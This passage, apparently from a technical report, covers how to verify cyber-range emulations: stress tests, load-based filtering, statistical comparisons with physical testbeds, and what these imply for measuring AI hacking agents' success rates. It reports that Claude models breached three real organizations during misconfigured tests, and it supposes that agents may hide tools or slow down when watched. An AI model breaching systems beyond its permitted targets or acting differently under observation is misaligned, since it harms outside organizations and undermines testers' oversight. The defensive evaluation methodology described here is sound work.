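Tukey's test compares only averages, and a crowded host can widen the spread without moving the average much. Thorpe and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the ratio of acceptability. They took the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the single-namespace results and calculated the share of runs at each other setting that fell inside it.

Both measures treat the runs as independent, but they were not. The 400 runs at 50 namespaces came from eight rounds, and the 50 runs in each round shared one host at the same time. A slow spell on the host could delay all 50, so the evidence may be closer to eight observations than to 400. The shift in alert times is probably real, since the distribution changed steadily as the team added namespaces, but it is less certain than the p-values imply.

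### A scenario that was hard to overload

For the command-and-control scenario, the team fixed the traffic at 1,000 harmless and 20 malicious packets a second. One in 1,000 harmless packets and three in 20 malicious packets carried the malware's signature, so Snort would raise about four alerts a second if it missed nothing. The team studied how many alerts Snort had raised by seconds 1, 5, 10 and 16.

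In the first test, the number of namespaces running at once made no detectable difference to the results, with no p-value below 0.05. Each namespace in this scenario has only four virtual machines, so it puts much less load on the host. The team's infrastructure could not run 50 or more namespaces, so the team halved the host's processors to 32 and repeated the test with up to 40. This time the alert counts at 20 and 40 namespaces clearly differed from those at one.

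The first result, which showed no change, is useful to someone who only wants to know how many copies fit on the 64-processor host. The team was looking for the breaking point, though, because it needed overloaded runs to derive its indicators.

Each comparison gives four p-values, one for each quantity of interest, and the team reported their average. The average can hide a difference in alert counts at one moment. If the p-values were 0.9 at three of the four moments and 0.001 at the other, the average would be about 0.68, which looks like agreement. Pinar and colleagues also report the lowest of the four, which is the safer figure to look at.

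The stress tests revealed faults as well as limits. In the final report, Pinar and colleagues say verification exposed "very subtle bugs" that appeared when many namespaces ran on one host. Thorpe and colleagues also found that results differed markedly depending on which physical computer ran the experiment, although the computers in the cluster should have had similar specifications. An analyst who runs one configuration on one computer and the next on another could mistake this difference for an effect of the settings. Running every configuration on each computer, or assigning runs to computers at random, prevents that.

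### Throwing out suspect runs

The team also hoped to use telemetry to check experiments that nobody had stress-tested. An analyst would discard any run whose telemetry crossed a limit. To test this method, Thorpe and colleagues labeled a run valid if its result fell within the middle 95 percent of the single-namespace results, then compared these labels with the ones based on telemetry.

In the scanning scenario, filtering by any of the three indicators brought the remaining runs closer to the reference. Load and throughput did this better than stolen cycles, but the load limit let through more invalid runs and the throughput limit discarded more valid ones. All three discarded many runs with acceptable alert times, especially at higher numbers of namespaces. The throughput limit was bound to discard valid runs because the team set it at the average of the single-namespace runs. If throughput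 varies symmetrically around its average, that limit discards about half of the undisturbed runs.

Less encouragingly, throughput may also have done well because a delay in the scan both lowers throughput and makes the alert late. A delayed scan sends roughly the same packets over a longer time, so an analyst who discards the runs with low throughput is more or less discarding the late alerts.

The handbook has the clearest evidence that filtering can fail. Pinar and colleagues discarded command-and-control runs in which the load exceeded 32, the number of processors. That left 180 of 200 runs at 20 namespaces and 53 of 200 at 40, and both groups still differed from the single-namespace runs (p = 0.001 for both). Thorpe and colleagues got better results with a limit of 14, but they chose and scored that limit on the same runs. They report no test on new data and expect the best limits to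 depend on the scenario.

Filtering out high-load runs can also introduce an error. The stress test held the traffic constant, so high loads came mainly from the number of copies. In an ordinary study, the load also depends on what happens inside the run. If the harmless traffic varies, for example, the busiest networks produce the highest loads, and Snort also misses the most on those networks. Discarding the high-load runs then makes the detector look better than it is.

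Filtering out runs that cross the load limit could have a large effect on an AI agent's estimated success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and the host is never crowded enough to affect the outcome. An agent that gets in then runs more programs, so suppose half of the successful runs cross the limit and a tenth of the failed runs do. Filtering leaves 20 successes and 54 failures, and the estimated success rate drops from 40 percent to 27 percent.

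Repeating only the 26 discarded runs does not fix this, because about 10 of the repeats would succeed, giving 30 successes in 100. It is safer to use a stress test to set the number of copies per host in advance, and to repeat the entire batch, successes and failures alike, if the host was overloaded. An analyst who does filter should also report the unfiltered success rate.

### Checks with a known answer

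An earlier method needs no undisturbed reference run for comparison. Heller (2013), in *Reproducible network research with high-fidelity emulation*, developed it for Mininet, an emulator that represents each machine as an isolated group of processes instead of a full virtual machine. The method relies on what he called network invariants, properties that hold in any correct run regardless of the experiment, host or emulation software. For example, a wired link should have a constant delay, and a queue should have a fixed capacity. A monitor logs the network's events, and the analyst checks them against the settings. If the experimenter has set a link's delay to 10 milliseconds and the log shows packets taking 14, the error is 4 milliseconds.

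These checks cover the network between the machines. If Snort gets too little processor time inside its own virtual machine, its alerts can come late even when every link keeps its proper delay. Thorpe and colleagues turned to processor telemetry because the results of their scenarios depend more on available resources than on timing errors. As a result, they had to give up universal rules and find new limits for each scenario.

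The SECURE method also depends heavily on its reference, a host running one copy, which the team assumed has enough resources. Thorpe and colleagues acknowledge that this could be hard to prove. Even one copy of a very large network might overload its host. One way to check is to reverse what the team did for the command-and-control scenario and give the single copy twice as many processors. If the result changes, the host was too small.

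Even a sound reference run only shows what the emulator produces when nothing disturbs it. *On the Fidelity of Network Experiments Using Single Machine Emulation* (2015), from Bell Labs, warns that Linux's network software can give wrong results if it is misconfigured. A stress test would not reveal this, because the same wrong setting would be present whether the emulator ran one copy or fifty. *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds*, by Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues, points out that virtualization itself also increases delays and reduces throughput. Measuring these effects requires a comparison with physical machines.

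### Stress-testing a range for AI agents

Testers of AI agents have the same reason to run many copies of a cyber range at once, since a single attempt can last hours. But using the agent for the stress test would be very expensive, because each attempt gives only a yes or a no and the results vary widely. Testers would need nearly 400 runs at each number of copies to have a good chance of telling a 40 percent success rate from a 50 percent one.

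A scripted attacker is a better probe because it carries out the same steps every time and the testers can measure how long each one takes. If the script takes much longer with 20 copies on the host than with one, or fails at a step that always worked before, the range is too crowded for the agent as well. This tests only the load the script creates. An agent that starts several scans at once, or cracks passwords on the range's own machines, may need far more processor time, so the testers should still watch the telemetry during the real runs.

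An agent's language model usually runs on its provider's servers, outside the range, and the agent has to wait for a reply before each step. This inference delay varies with how busy the servers are, while the emulated network and its defenders keep running in real time.

The delay can change the outcome in either direction. In the scanning scenario, suppose an agent probes one host after each reply and comes to five closed hosts in a row. If a reply takes 10 seconds, the five resets arrive within 40 seconds and Snort raises an alert. If a reply takes 20 seconds, the resets are spread over 80 seconds and there is no alert, so the slow server makes the agent look stealthier. Against defenders who disconnect an infected computer after half an hour, the same delay would make the agent look less capable, because the agent would get half as many steps. Even without defenders, the delay reduces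 the number of steps that fit in the time limit. Eight hours allow 960 steps at 30 seconds each, but only 480 at a minute each.

A real attacker would also have to wait for a model, so it is better to treat inference delay as an uncertain input than purely as an artifact. The testers can record how long each reply took and repeat some runs with faster or slower replies. They could also pause the emulated network while the model is working, but the resulting success rate would apply to an attacker whose model answers instantly.

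### Broken ranges that look like failed attacks

A range can also fail outright. A target machine may not start, or the software that runs the agent's commands may crash. In the results, such a run looks the same as one where the agent tried everything and did not get in.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 15 of 50 runs, and the logs later show that the target was down in 10 of the other 35. Counting those 10 as failures gives a success rate of 30 percent. Leaving them out gives 15 of 40, or 37.5 percent. Either figure could be wrong, because the 10 runs may differ from the rest. A target has more time to go down during a long run, and a run may be long because the agent has got far or because it is stuck. Without further assumptions, the testers can say only that the rate lies between 30 percent, if all 10 would have failed, and 50 percent, if all would have succeeded.

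If the agent crashes a service by attacking it clumsily, the run is a fair failure, because the same thing could happen in a real intrusion. To tell such crashes from ones the emulator causes, the testers need to know when the problem began. Before each run, they can check that the route to the target exists by running a scripted attack that is known to work, then restore the range to its starting state. If the route was open at the start and closed at the end, they can often find the cause in the log of the agent's commands.

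### Isolation that was not in place

The most serious verification failures so far have been misconfigured tests, which had nothing to do with processor time. On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, ran some of the year's misconfigured tests. The testers meant the models to attack only targets set up for the purpose, but the tests did not confine them to those targets.

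If an agent can reach the internet from a cyber range, the range fails verification in SECURE's terms, because it is meant to be closed. The agent can do real damage to outsiders, and the measured success rate no longer shows how often it succeeds inside the range. It may spend hours on machines that were never part of the test, and the testers will record a failure. It may also find help online that the test was meant to withhold, and the testers will record a success it could not have achieved inside.

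SECURE's telemetry would not catch this, because a host with a low load and no stolen cycles passes every indicator whether or not the network on it is closed. Heller's approach suits the problem much better, because the right answer is known in advance and no reference run is needed. No packet should cross the boundary of the range except on connections the testers have approved, such as the one to the model's provider.

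Before a run, testers can check that the range is isolated by trying to reach an outside computer of their own from every machine in it. During the run, they can log traffic at the boundary and stop at the first packet that should not be there. They need to check each copy separately, because a mistake in setting up one copy's network may be missing from the others. The copies should also be closed to one another, because if two agents can reach each other's machines, their runs are no longer separate attempts. The SECURE team gave each namespace its own virtual network to keep its copies apart.

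Testers who discover after a set of runs that the boundary was open should close the range and repeat every run since it opened. All of those runs took place under the wrong conditions, including those in which the agent never tried to leave. Discarding only the runs in which the agent got out would repeat the mistake of filtering by load. The agents that got out may well have been the more persistent ones, in which case the remaining runs would understate what the agent can do.

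## Comparing emulated results with other testbeds and physical machines

To check whether an emulated network behaves like real equipment, which stress tests can't show, the SECURE team compared its scanning scenario with runs on a different emulator, on ordinary computers without virtualization, and on a testbed with real power-grid devices. A separate Sandia project made a similar comparison with web traffic.

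### Measuring how well two sets of runs match

Each run of the scanning scenario gives a count of the ports found at every second. A hundred runs on each of two testbeds give two sets of a hundred counts at second 20. In *Comparing reproduced cyber experimentation studies across different emulation testbeds*, Tarman, Rollins and colleagues (2021) tried four measures of how well two such sets match.

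To see how the measures differ, suppose a network has four open ports. By second 20, a scan on testbed A has found exactly two of them in every run, while a scan on testbed B has found none in half of its runs and all four in the other half.

The t-test compares averages. The analyst calculates

t = (m₁ − m₂) / (s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the two averages, s is the pooled spread of the counts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3 ports, with a spread of one port and 100 runs on each side, t would be 2.1 and the p-value about 0.035, so the test would report a difference. But testbeds A and B both average two ports. Here t is zero and the p-value is 1, which signals a perfect match, although no run on A looks like any run on B.

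The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or KS test, compares whole distributions. For each testbed, the analyst plots the share of runs that have found no ports, at most one, at most two, and so on. This curve is the cumulative distribution, and the KS distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. By second 20, half of the runs on B have found nothing, and none of the runs on A have, so the distance is 0.5. At the usual 5 percent level, the test rejects the idea that the distributions are equal if the distance exceeds

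√( −ln(0.025) × (n₁ + n₂) / (2 n₁ n₂) )

With 100 runs on each side, this limit is 0.19, so the test easily distinguishes A from B. With 1,000 runs each, the limit is 0.06.

The area metric adds up the gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest. In the example, the gap is 0.5 at zero, one, two and three ports, so the area is 2 ports. This means that turning the results from A into those from B would require shifting each run by two ports on average. There is no accepted limit above which an area counts as a mismatch.

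The relative Hausdorff distance comes from the study of large graphs, such as maps of who is linked to whom. It is the smallest percentage that makes two curves match everywhere when each point may shift both horizontally and vertically by up to that percentage of its own values. This works badly when the counts are small. Suppose two testbeds agree in 99 of 100 runs, and in the remaining run one has found no ports and the other has found one. At zero ports, the first curve has a height of 0.01 and the second a height of zero. The point can't shift horizontally, because any percentage of zero is zero, and the vertical gap is 100 percent of the first curve's height. The relative Hausdorff distance is therefore 1, although the KS distance is only 0.01.

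Tarman's team saw this kind of jump in its own data, where the relative Hausdorff distance often went to 1 as soon as the curves were slightly offset. The team attributed this to the narrow range and stair-step shape of the port counts and dropped the metric. It also dropped the t-test because an average summarizes such data poorly. It kept the KS test, which has a formal limit, and the area metric, which detects small differences that leave the KS p-value at 1.

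### The same scan on a second emulator

Texas A&M's Resilient Energy Systems Laboratory (RESLab) ran the scanning scenario in CORE, an open-source network emulator. CORE represents each machine as a container, an isolated environment that shares its host's operating system, while Sandia's minimega network represents each machine as a virtual machine with its own operating system. Sandia used a server with 32 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory, while Texas A&M ran all of CORE inside a single virtual machine with 16 processors and 32 gigabytes.

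Both teams used the same versions of Nmap and Snort and the same two attack settings. In the slow scan, Nmap probed four hosts at a time with a delay of ten seconds, and in the fast scan it probed six at a time with a delay of five seconds. The teams tested each setting with and without two sources of randomness, a shuffled scan order and the loss of one packet in ten, and ran every combination 100 times.

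Sandia had already published the original study and now shared its network layout, orchestration and Snort configuration files. The Texas team still needed a good deal of help, because some details were missing:

- The published study had always shuffled the scan order, so it gave no fixed order for the runs without randomness, nor did it say which addresses were open, closed or filtered.
- It mentioned a standard Linux firewall tool for dropping packets, but did not give the rules.
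- One team restarted Snort between runs and the other left it running. Snort counts resets over 60 seconds, so resets from one run could bring forward the alert in the next.

The Snort problem caused large discrepancies, which the teams could explain only after they exchanged alert files and packet recordings. A reader who had only the published paper could easily have blamed containers. Pinar and colleagues likewise concluded in the final report that it can be hard to tell a platform effect from a difference in setup, so the comparison needs people who know the software well.

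Once the set-ups were aligned, the port counts without randomness were identical at every second. With both sources of randomness on, the averages differed slightly, by up to about 0.2 ports in the slow scan, but the KS test showed no significant difference. The results matched more closely for the fast scan than for the slow one, which lasts longer and gives the runs more time to diverge.

The KS test was harder to interpret for the times of Snort's first alert. In the fast scan without randomness, the p-value was zero, indicating that the testbeds differed, but the alert times differed by only milliseconds, which would not matter to a defender. The p-value was so low because the alert times on each testbed were packed so tightly that the two clusters did not overlap. In the slow scan with randomness, the p-value was 0.155, which counts as agreement, even though the alert times differed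 by tens of seconds, which might matter.

### The same scan on physical machines

The team's first physical comparison used Carnac, a computing cluster at Sandia. The machines were identical, and each took on one role, such as scanner or target. They ran the same operating systems and applications as the virtual machines, so the comparison mostly isolated the effect of virtualization, apart from a few differences in network setup. Pinar and colleagues say that the port counts and Snort's detection times "matched up very well", and they attribute this partly to the identical operating systems. For the same reason, the match reveals little about field devices such as a substation's remote terminal unit, a small specialized computer with its own network software and much less processing power.

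For this reason, the team repeated the comparison at Texas A&M with real devices. The final report described the results as preliminary, and *Validating an emulation-based cybersecurity model with a physical testbed* (Huang, Wlazlo and colleagues, 2023) gave a full account two years later. An automation controller and three protective relays, which disconnect a power line when they detect a fault, now served as the four open hosts, the ones an attacker wants to find. CORE emulated the other 20 of the 24 hosts, and access rules in a physical network switch blocked probes to the 12 filtered hosts. Nmap and Snort ran on two laptops.

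Each side ran every scenario 1,000 times. A trial at Texas A&M took three minutes for the fast scan and five for the slow one, so the eight scenarios come to about 22 days of continuous running. Trials on the physical testbed had to run one after another, whereas an emulator can run several copies at once.

The team ran into several problems unrelated to relays while getting the testbed to work. At first, the switch copied each packet to Snort twice, once on the way in and once on the way out, so Snort raised twice as many alerts. The laptops' clocks had to be synchronized, or packets from one trial could end up in another trial's folder. Nmap did not scan across the two subnetworks from a Windows laptop, so the team used Linux.

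Without randomness, the emulated and physical results again agreed perfectly. With randomness, the KS p-value stayed above 0.05 at every second in both the fast and the slow scan. For closed ports, the results came closest to disagreeing between seconds 80 and 130 of the slow scan. Huang and colleagues concluded that the minimega model was "validated with respect to physical experiments", both with and without randomness.

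The teams compared only port discovery. Pinar and colleagues say in the final report that the teams ran out of time to compare detection times, and the 2023 paper doesn't add that comparison. The relays would have contributed little to it anyway, because Snort's scan alert depends on resets from the closed hosts, all eight of which were containers. The evidence for agreement on detection therefore comes from the Carnac runs and Sandia's comparison with CORE.

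The scan's slow pace also makes it easy for the results to agree. Nmap waits five or ten seconds between groups of probes, and the team counted the ports once a second. If a relay took a fifth of a second longer to answer than a virtual machine, the count would seldom change. Huang and colleagues chose real devices partly to see whether the devices' limited processing power would distort the results, and it evidently does not in a slow scan of one port per device. They would learn much more from a test that sent hundreds of requests a second to a relay.

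The most revealing result was that Nmap could not at first scan the physical relays or controller, because they accepted connections only from the automation controller in the control centre. In Sandia's emulation, the four open hosts respond to any machine. The team removed this difference by reconfiguring the equipment to fit the model, adding the Nmap laptop to the devices' list of approved addresses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would have to impersonate the control-centre device.

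Configuring the relays to answer the scanner was a reasonable way to study timing. The comparison shows that relays configured this way are found about as quickly as emulated hosts, but not that an intruder on an engineering workstation would find them.

### Why a failure to find a difference is weak evidence

The KS test assumes that the two distributions are equal and checks for evidence that they differ. A high p-value means the test did not find enough evidence, which can happen because the distributions are close or because there are too few runs. With 100 runs on each testbed, as in the CORE comparison, the share of runs that had found at most one port could be 40 percent on one testbed and 58 percent on the other, and the test would still not reject equality.

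The problem is worse for port counts. The usual p-value formula assumes a continuous quantity, but the number of open ports found can only be a whole number from zero to four. The formula therefore gives p-values that are too high, which makes the testbeds look more alike than they should.

The two sides of the physical comparison also had a known difference in packet loss. In Sandia's original emulation, every machine dropped a tenth of the packets it received. Texas A&M could not configure this on the relays, so only the Nmap laptop dropped packets. If Sandia's 1,000 runs used the original setting, a probe and its answer both got through 81 percent of the time on Sandia's side and 90 percent on Texas A&M's. Nmap can resend a lost probe, which hides some of the effect. Still, the test did not detect this difference in the inputs.

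To check how stable the p-values were, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 runs at random from each network, allowing repeats, and recalculated the p-value. They did this 500 times. In the fast scan, the lowest 5 percent of the p-values were often below 0.05 and sometimes near zero until about second 35. In the slow scan, they fell below 0.05 only between about seconds 75 and 120. The researchers took these p-values as strong support for equality. The p-values are better read as a measure of how much the result varies, because redrawing the same runs adds no information about how close the two networks are.

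Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the testbeds differ meaningfully unless the data rule that out. The analyst first sets a tolerance, the largest difference that would not matter for the intended use, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger one. A common version calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between the testbeds' averages. The testbeds count as equivalent if the entire interval lies within the tolerance.

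Suppose the averages differ by 0.2 ports, the counts have a spread of 0.8 ports, and the analyst has chosen a tolerance of 0.3 ports.

| Runs on each side | Ordinary t-test | 90 percent interval for the difference | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No significant difference (p = 0.08) | 0.01 to 0.39 ports | Not shown to be equivalent |
| 1,000 | Clear difference (p below 0.001) | 0.14 to 0.26 ports | Equivalent |

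Under an ordinary significance test, results are more likely to appear to agree when the study is smaller. An equivalence test requires enough runs to support a claim of agreement, and results can pass it even when there is a small real difference between them.

Researchers can do the same with distributions by limiting the KS distance, and SECURE's comparison with physical machines would probably meet such a limit fairly well. For open ports in the slow scan, Huang and colleagues report p-values that stayed above roughly 0.4. With 1,000 runs on each side, this corresponds to an observed gap of about 4 percentage points at most. Allowing for chance, the true gap at any given second is probably below 10 points. That could be acceptable to someone who needs only a rough idea of how fast a scan proceeds, and it is a more useful finding than a failure to reject equality.

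The tolerance has to be based on how the result will be used. For alert times, a tolerance of one second would reverse both of the odd results from the CORE comparison. The millisecond difference would pass easily. The slow scan would probably fail, because 100 runs are too few to estimate the average to within a second when alert times are spread over tens of seconds.

### Web requests on physical and virtual hardware

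A separate Sandia National Laboratories project, described in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Emulations (LDRD Report)* (2019), studied the emulator itself with a much simpler workload. It aimed to find where and how emulations differ from the real world, especially in behaviour, since researchers already knew more about the loss of speed.

In *Virtually the Same*, Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues (2019) ran ApacheBench, a program that requests the same web page repeatedly, on one machine and the web server on another. They varied the page size (500 bytes, 1 megabyte or 16 megabytes), the link speed, and the network driver, which is the software a virtual machine's operating system uses to send and receive packets. The e1000 driver is for an emulated version of a real network card, while the virtio driver is for a card that exists only in virtual machines and is designed to be faster. The team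 ran each configuration ten times, for up to 90 seconds per run.

The researchers called two results close if their averages differed by no more than 10 percent. They describe this tolerance as arbitrary and say an expert on the application should set it, but the SECURE comparisons stated no tolerance. The table gives the average number of requests completed per second.

| Link speed | Page size | Physical | virtio | e1000 |
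|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 500 bytes | 14,420 | 13,590 | 6,476 |
| 1 Gbps | 1 MB | 112 | 113 | 113 |
| 1 Gbps | 16 MB | 6.97 | 7.09 | 7.05 |
| 10 Gbps | 500 bytes | 13,080 | 13,631 | 6,734 |
| 10 Gbps | 1 MB | 638 | 590 | 144 |
| 10 Gbps | 16 MB | 50.0 | 44.5 | 13.2 |

Under the 10 percent rule, virtio matches the physical machines in five of the six rows and e1000 matches them in two. The e1000 driver matches them only where the link is the bottleneck. There, 112 one-megabyte pages a second nearly fill a 1 Gbps connection, so every set-up runs at the same speed. On the faster link, e1000 delivers large pages at about a quarter of the physical machines' rate.

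Part of the trouble was a fault that stalled the server for 13 seconds, or a multiple of that, in many e1000 runs. The server behaved as if the client had never confirmed receipt of the data. According to the virtual machines' logs, the operating system had reset the network card several times, which is a common sign of a driver bug. minimega uses the e1000 driver by default, so experimenters who don't choose a driver will get it.

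The agreement between virtio and the physical machines is weaker than the table suggests, because measurement slowed the physical machines more. The team recorded packets on the physical machines themselves, but recorded the virtual machines' packets from the host. When the team switched off all its instruments and repeated some of the tests, the physical machines sped up by about 14 percent on small pages. With 500-byte pages on the 1 Gbps link, virtio went from 6 percent slower than the physical machines to 13 percent slower, which fails the 10 percent rule. With 16-megabyte pages on the 10 Gbps link, it went from 11 percent slower to 30 percent slower.

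The hardware also differed, with the physical tests running on older computers with 24 logical processors and the virtual tests on newer ones with 64. The differences in their results therefore combine the effect of virtualization with the effect of a better machine.

To compare behaviour as well as speed, the team recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system, such as reading data from the network. From each recording it built a Markov chain, a diagram that gives the probability that each call follows another. If a program follows three quarters of its "read" calls with another "read" and the rest with "close", the diagram has an arrow from "read" back to itself with probability 0.75 and one from "read" to "close" with probability 0.25. Two machines that do the same work in the same order should produce the same diagram, even if one is faster.

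The diagrams were nearly identical on physical and virtual machines. Crussell and colleagues later found that many of the sequences matched exactly once they collapsed repeated reads into one. By then they had run more than 10,000 experiments on three clusters and collected over half a petabyte of data.

The number of reads and the number of packets did differ, sometimes widely. All the testbeds received the same megabyte but divided it differently. An operating system can pass a large block of data to the network card, which then splits it into packets. This is called segmentation offloading, and how it works depends on the driver. Someone studying how quickly a server delivers web pages can ignore the packet counts, but they matter when testing a detector that counts packets or looks for unusual packet sizes, because the choice of driver alone could change the detector's input.

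Crussell and colleagues also warn against relying on significance tests when data are plentiful. With enough runs, even a 0.1 percent reduction in delay will be statistically significant, but whether it matters depends on the application. In most of their measurements, the spread between repeated runs was close to zero, so a few repeats would have been enough.

### Mistakes that two testbeds share

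Model-form error is the error that remains when an emulator works as designed. It has several sources, and each comparison reveals only some of them. Running the scan on both minimega and CORE tests whether the choice of emulator matters. The Carnac comparison tests whether virtualization matters, and the relay comparison tests whether the make of the target device matters. None of these comparisons can test the scenario itself, because both sides use the same description of it.

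Every version of the scanning study has 24 target hosts, one port to check on each, one copy of Snort, and an attacker who already controls a workstation and runs Nmap with fixed settings. If a real utility has a second detector in each substation, or an engineer who notices the slow workstation, none of the testbeds includes that, and their results still agree. Huang and colleagues suggest that the similar results from the CORE and physical comparisons make the study more credible. The agreement does make a set-up error on one testbed less likely, but it can't show the effect of anything the shared scenario leaves out.

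SECURE uses hierarchical validation. The analyst first validates each component or attack step alone, such as a malicious email or a command-and-control channel. The analyst then validates groups of steps, such as an email followed by the exploit it delivers, and finally the whole attack. Pinar and colleagues describe this method in the final report as current best practice, since no standard exists for benchmarking cyber emulations.

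SECURE tested only the scanning step against physical equipment. The team compared the emulated command-and-control channel only with formulas, which leave out more than the emulation does. Both validation studies in the final report, reproduction and physical validation, use the scanning scenario, so the upper levels of the hierarchy were planned but not carried out.

The upper levels matter because steps can interact. An alert from the command-and-control channel on Monday may lead an administrator to watch the control centre more closely on Tuesday, when the scan begins. A password found on the first computer may make the scan unnecessary. Validating each step separately would miss both effects, so even a perfect match on the scan is weak evidence that the results would match for a whole intrusion, which takes days and passes through nine states.

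Agreement also applies only to the attacker the researchers used. Nmap sends a limited set of packets, and the emulator only has to reproduce the responses to those. A human intruder or an AI agent may try anything the machines allow, such as reading old emails, guessing a password from a file name, or looking up the exact version of a relay's software. The emulator then has to get many more details of the network right, and the researchers don't know in advance which ones.

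### The gap between an AI range and a real network

A cyber range for AI agents is a model of a real network, so a success rate measured on it also contains model-form error. These ranges commonly have no one defending the network while the agent works, little other activity, and few machines. The effect of each simplification on the success rate depends on the agent.

Testing without defenders almost always makes the agent look better. Testers can estimate by how much if they run a detector and record its alerts, even if nobody responds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs but sets off at least one alert before reaching the target in 30 of those 40. Its success rate would be 10 percent if defenders always reacted in time and 40 percent if they never did, and the rate against a real security team would fall somewhere in between. This range assumes that the agent would behave the same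 way with defenders present, but an agent that knows it is being watched may slow down, hide its tools, or give up on a noisy route that would otherwise have worked.

Background activity, or noise, can help or hurt the agent. In SECURE's command-and-control stress test, 1,000 harmless packets a second, one in 1,000 of which resembled malware, would produce about 3,600 false alerts an hour. An agent that caused ten more could easily go unnoticed. But real file servers also hold years of irrelevant documents, and the agent has to read through some of them to find a useful password. The search is trivial on a range with 20 files, one of which contains the password.

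Network size mostly affects how long the attack takes. In the Texas experiments, Nmap needed just under two minutes on average to scan 24 hosts. At the same pace, 2,400 hosts would take more than three hours, a large part of an eight-hour limit. The agent could scan faster, but that would be more likely to trigger the detector. A larger network may also help the agent, because it is more likely to include a computer with an old, unpatched program or a forgotten account.

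Testers can't assume that omissions always favour the attacker or always favour the defender. For example, a range designer who doesn't know about the relays' list of approved addresses builds a network that is easier to attack than the real one. But a designer who configures the list correctly on every device may build one that is harder to attack, because somebody in a real substation may have switched the list off during maintenance and never switched it back on.

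To measure how much results on the range differ from those on the physical network it is meant to represent, testers would have to run the same agent on both and compare the difference with a stated tolerance. If the true success rate is 40 percent in both places, they need about 410 runs on each for an 80 percent chance of showing that the rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. At eight hours a run, the physical runs would take 137 days on a single network. With a tolerance of 20 points, testers need about 100 runs on each, and the physical runs would take 34 days.

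Testers can find errors in the model without hundreds of runs by following the lower levels of SECURE's hierarchy. They can begin with a scripted attack, which hardly varies between runs, and check on both networks whether each step works, how long it takes and which alerts it triggers. If a step works on the range but fails on the physical network, the model has an error, and testers should record the failure before changing anything to make the networks match. They can then run the agent a few dozen times on the physical network to see how far it gets, which commands fail there but not on the range, and whether it finds routes that the range lacks.

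A few dozen runs can reveal large errors, though they won't give a precise success rate. If the agent succeeds in 16 of 40 runs on the range and in one of 40 on the physical copy, something important is missing from the range. But a physical copy in a laboratory has no employees, customers or years of accumulated files unless the testers add them, so it can lack some of the same things as the range.

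Real break-ins provide evidence from networks that nobody designed as a test. Claude models breached three real organizations during the misconfigured tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, which showed that such agents can get into live systems. But calculating a success rate also requires the number of organizations the agents tried to breach. The rate would be 75 percent if they tried four and 1 percent if they tried 300. Outside organizations often don't notice failed attempts, and the testers may not have counted them. The targets are not a random sample either, because an agent that leaves its test environment is likely to enter systems that are poorly secured.

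## Repeating runs and putting an interval on a success rate

A scan that finds two open ports by second 20 in one run may find three by then in the next, even with the same settings. SECURE's researchers repeated their runs to measure this variation and judge how far to trust their averages. Testers of AI agents need to repeat their runs for the same reasons.

### Why identical runs differ

In the handbook, Pinar and colleagues attribute the randomness to start-up timing and small changes in the order of system calls. When 27 virtual machines start on one host, they finish booting in a slightly different order each time, and a probe may then leave a few milliseconds earlier or later.

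A threshold can turn such small shifts into large ones. If a scan's first and fifth resets arrive 59.9 seconds apart, Snort raises its alert at the fifth, but if they arrive 60.1 seconds apart, it can't alert until a sixth arrives, which in a slow scan can take many seconds.

The number of repeats needed depends on the experiment. Web-request measurements at Sandia hardly varied between runs, so a few repeats were enough. The scanning scenario added deliberate randomness by shuffling the scan order and dropping packets, and the SECURE team collected datasets with 1,000 replicates. If Snort raised an alert in 700 of 1,000 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true alert rate would be about 67 to 73 percent. With alerts in 70 of 100 runs, it would be about 60 to 79 percent.

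Each run also produces one count per second, and neighbouring counts are closely related because a port that Nmap has found stays found. Pinar and colleagues looked for a few underlying patterns that would explain most of the differences between runs. They compared principal component analysis, the standard method for this, with a version made for discrete data. The standard method explained more of the variance but reproduced the original counts less accurately.

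The team ran a test at each time step in its scanning comparisons. Pinar and colleagues did the same in the command-and-control study, using the KS test to compare the emulation with the formulas at each time period. Running many tests produces false alarms, as with the 28 pairs in the stress test, but here the tests are related because the counts at neighbouring seconds are related. The chance of at least one false alarm among 16 tests lies between 5 percent, if the counts were perfectly correlated, and 56 percent, if they were independent. A single low p-value among 16 is therefore weak evidence of a mismatch, and several low ones in a row may reflect one chance difference that carried over from second to second. Choosing one or two times in advance avoids the problem.

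### More settings or more replicates

When the inputs are uncertain too, the analyst has to divide the available runs between new settings and repeats of old ones. Suppose the analyst draws M settings at random and runs each of them R times. The variance of the overall average is then

B/M + W/(M × R)

B, the between-setting variance, measures how much the true average differs from one setting to another. W, the within-setting variance, measures how much replicates differ at the same setting. Adding replicates reduces only the second term, so the error from having tried only 40 settings remains however many times the analyst repeats them.

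The ranges in SECURE's detailed command-and-control study, which used 40 settings with ten replicates each, give a rough idea of the sizes of B and W. If Snort missed nothing, alerts came at random moments, and the two inputs for harmless traffic followed log-uniform distributions, the average run would have about four alerts by second 10, with B about 8 and W about 4.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error of the average number of alerts |
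|---|---|---|
| 40 settings, 1 run each | 40 | 0.55 |
| 40 settings, 10 runs each | 400 | 0.46 |
| 40 settings, 100 runs each | 4,000 | 0.45 |
| 400 settings, 1 run each | 400 | 0.17 |

Under these assumptions, 58 runs at 58 different settings would estimate the average as precisely as the team's 400 runs did. The formula assumes purely random draws, so a Latin hypercube sample would give a more precise estimate than the formula predicts.

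If running a new setting takes no more resources than repeating an old one, one run per setting is the best way to estimate an overall average. A stress test still needs repeats because it holds the settings fixed. Estimating W also requires repeating at least some settings, since a single run at each one mixes the two kinds of variance. The team also compared the emulation with the formulas setting by setting, and averaging ten runs removes much of the noise from that comparison.

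Sometimes a new setting is expensive, for example because someone has to build a new network. If a new setting costs S and a run costs C, the best number of replicates is

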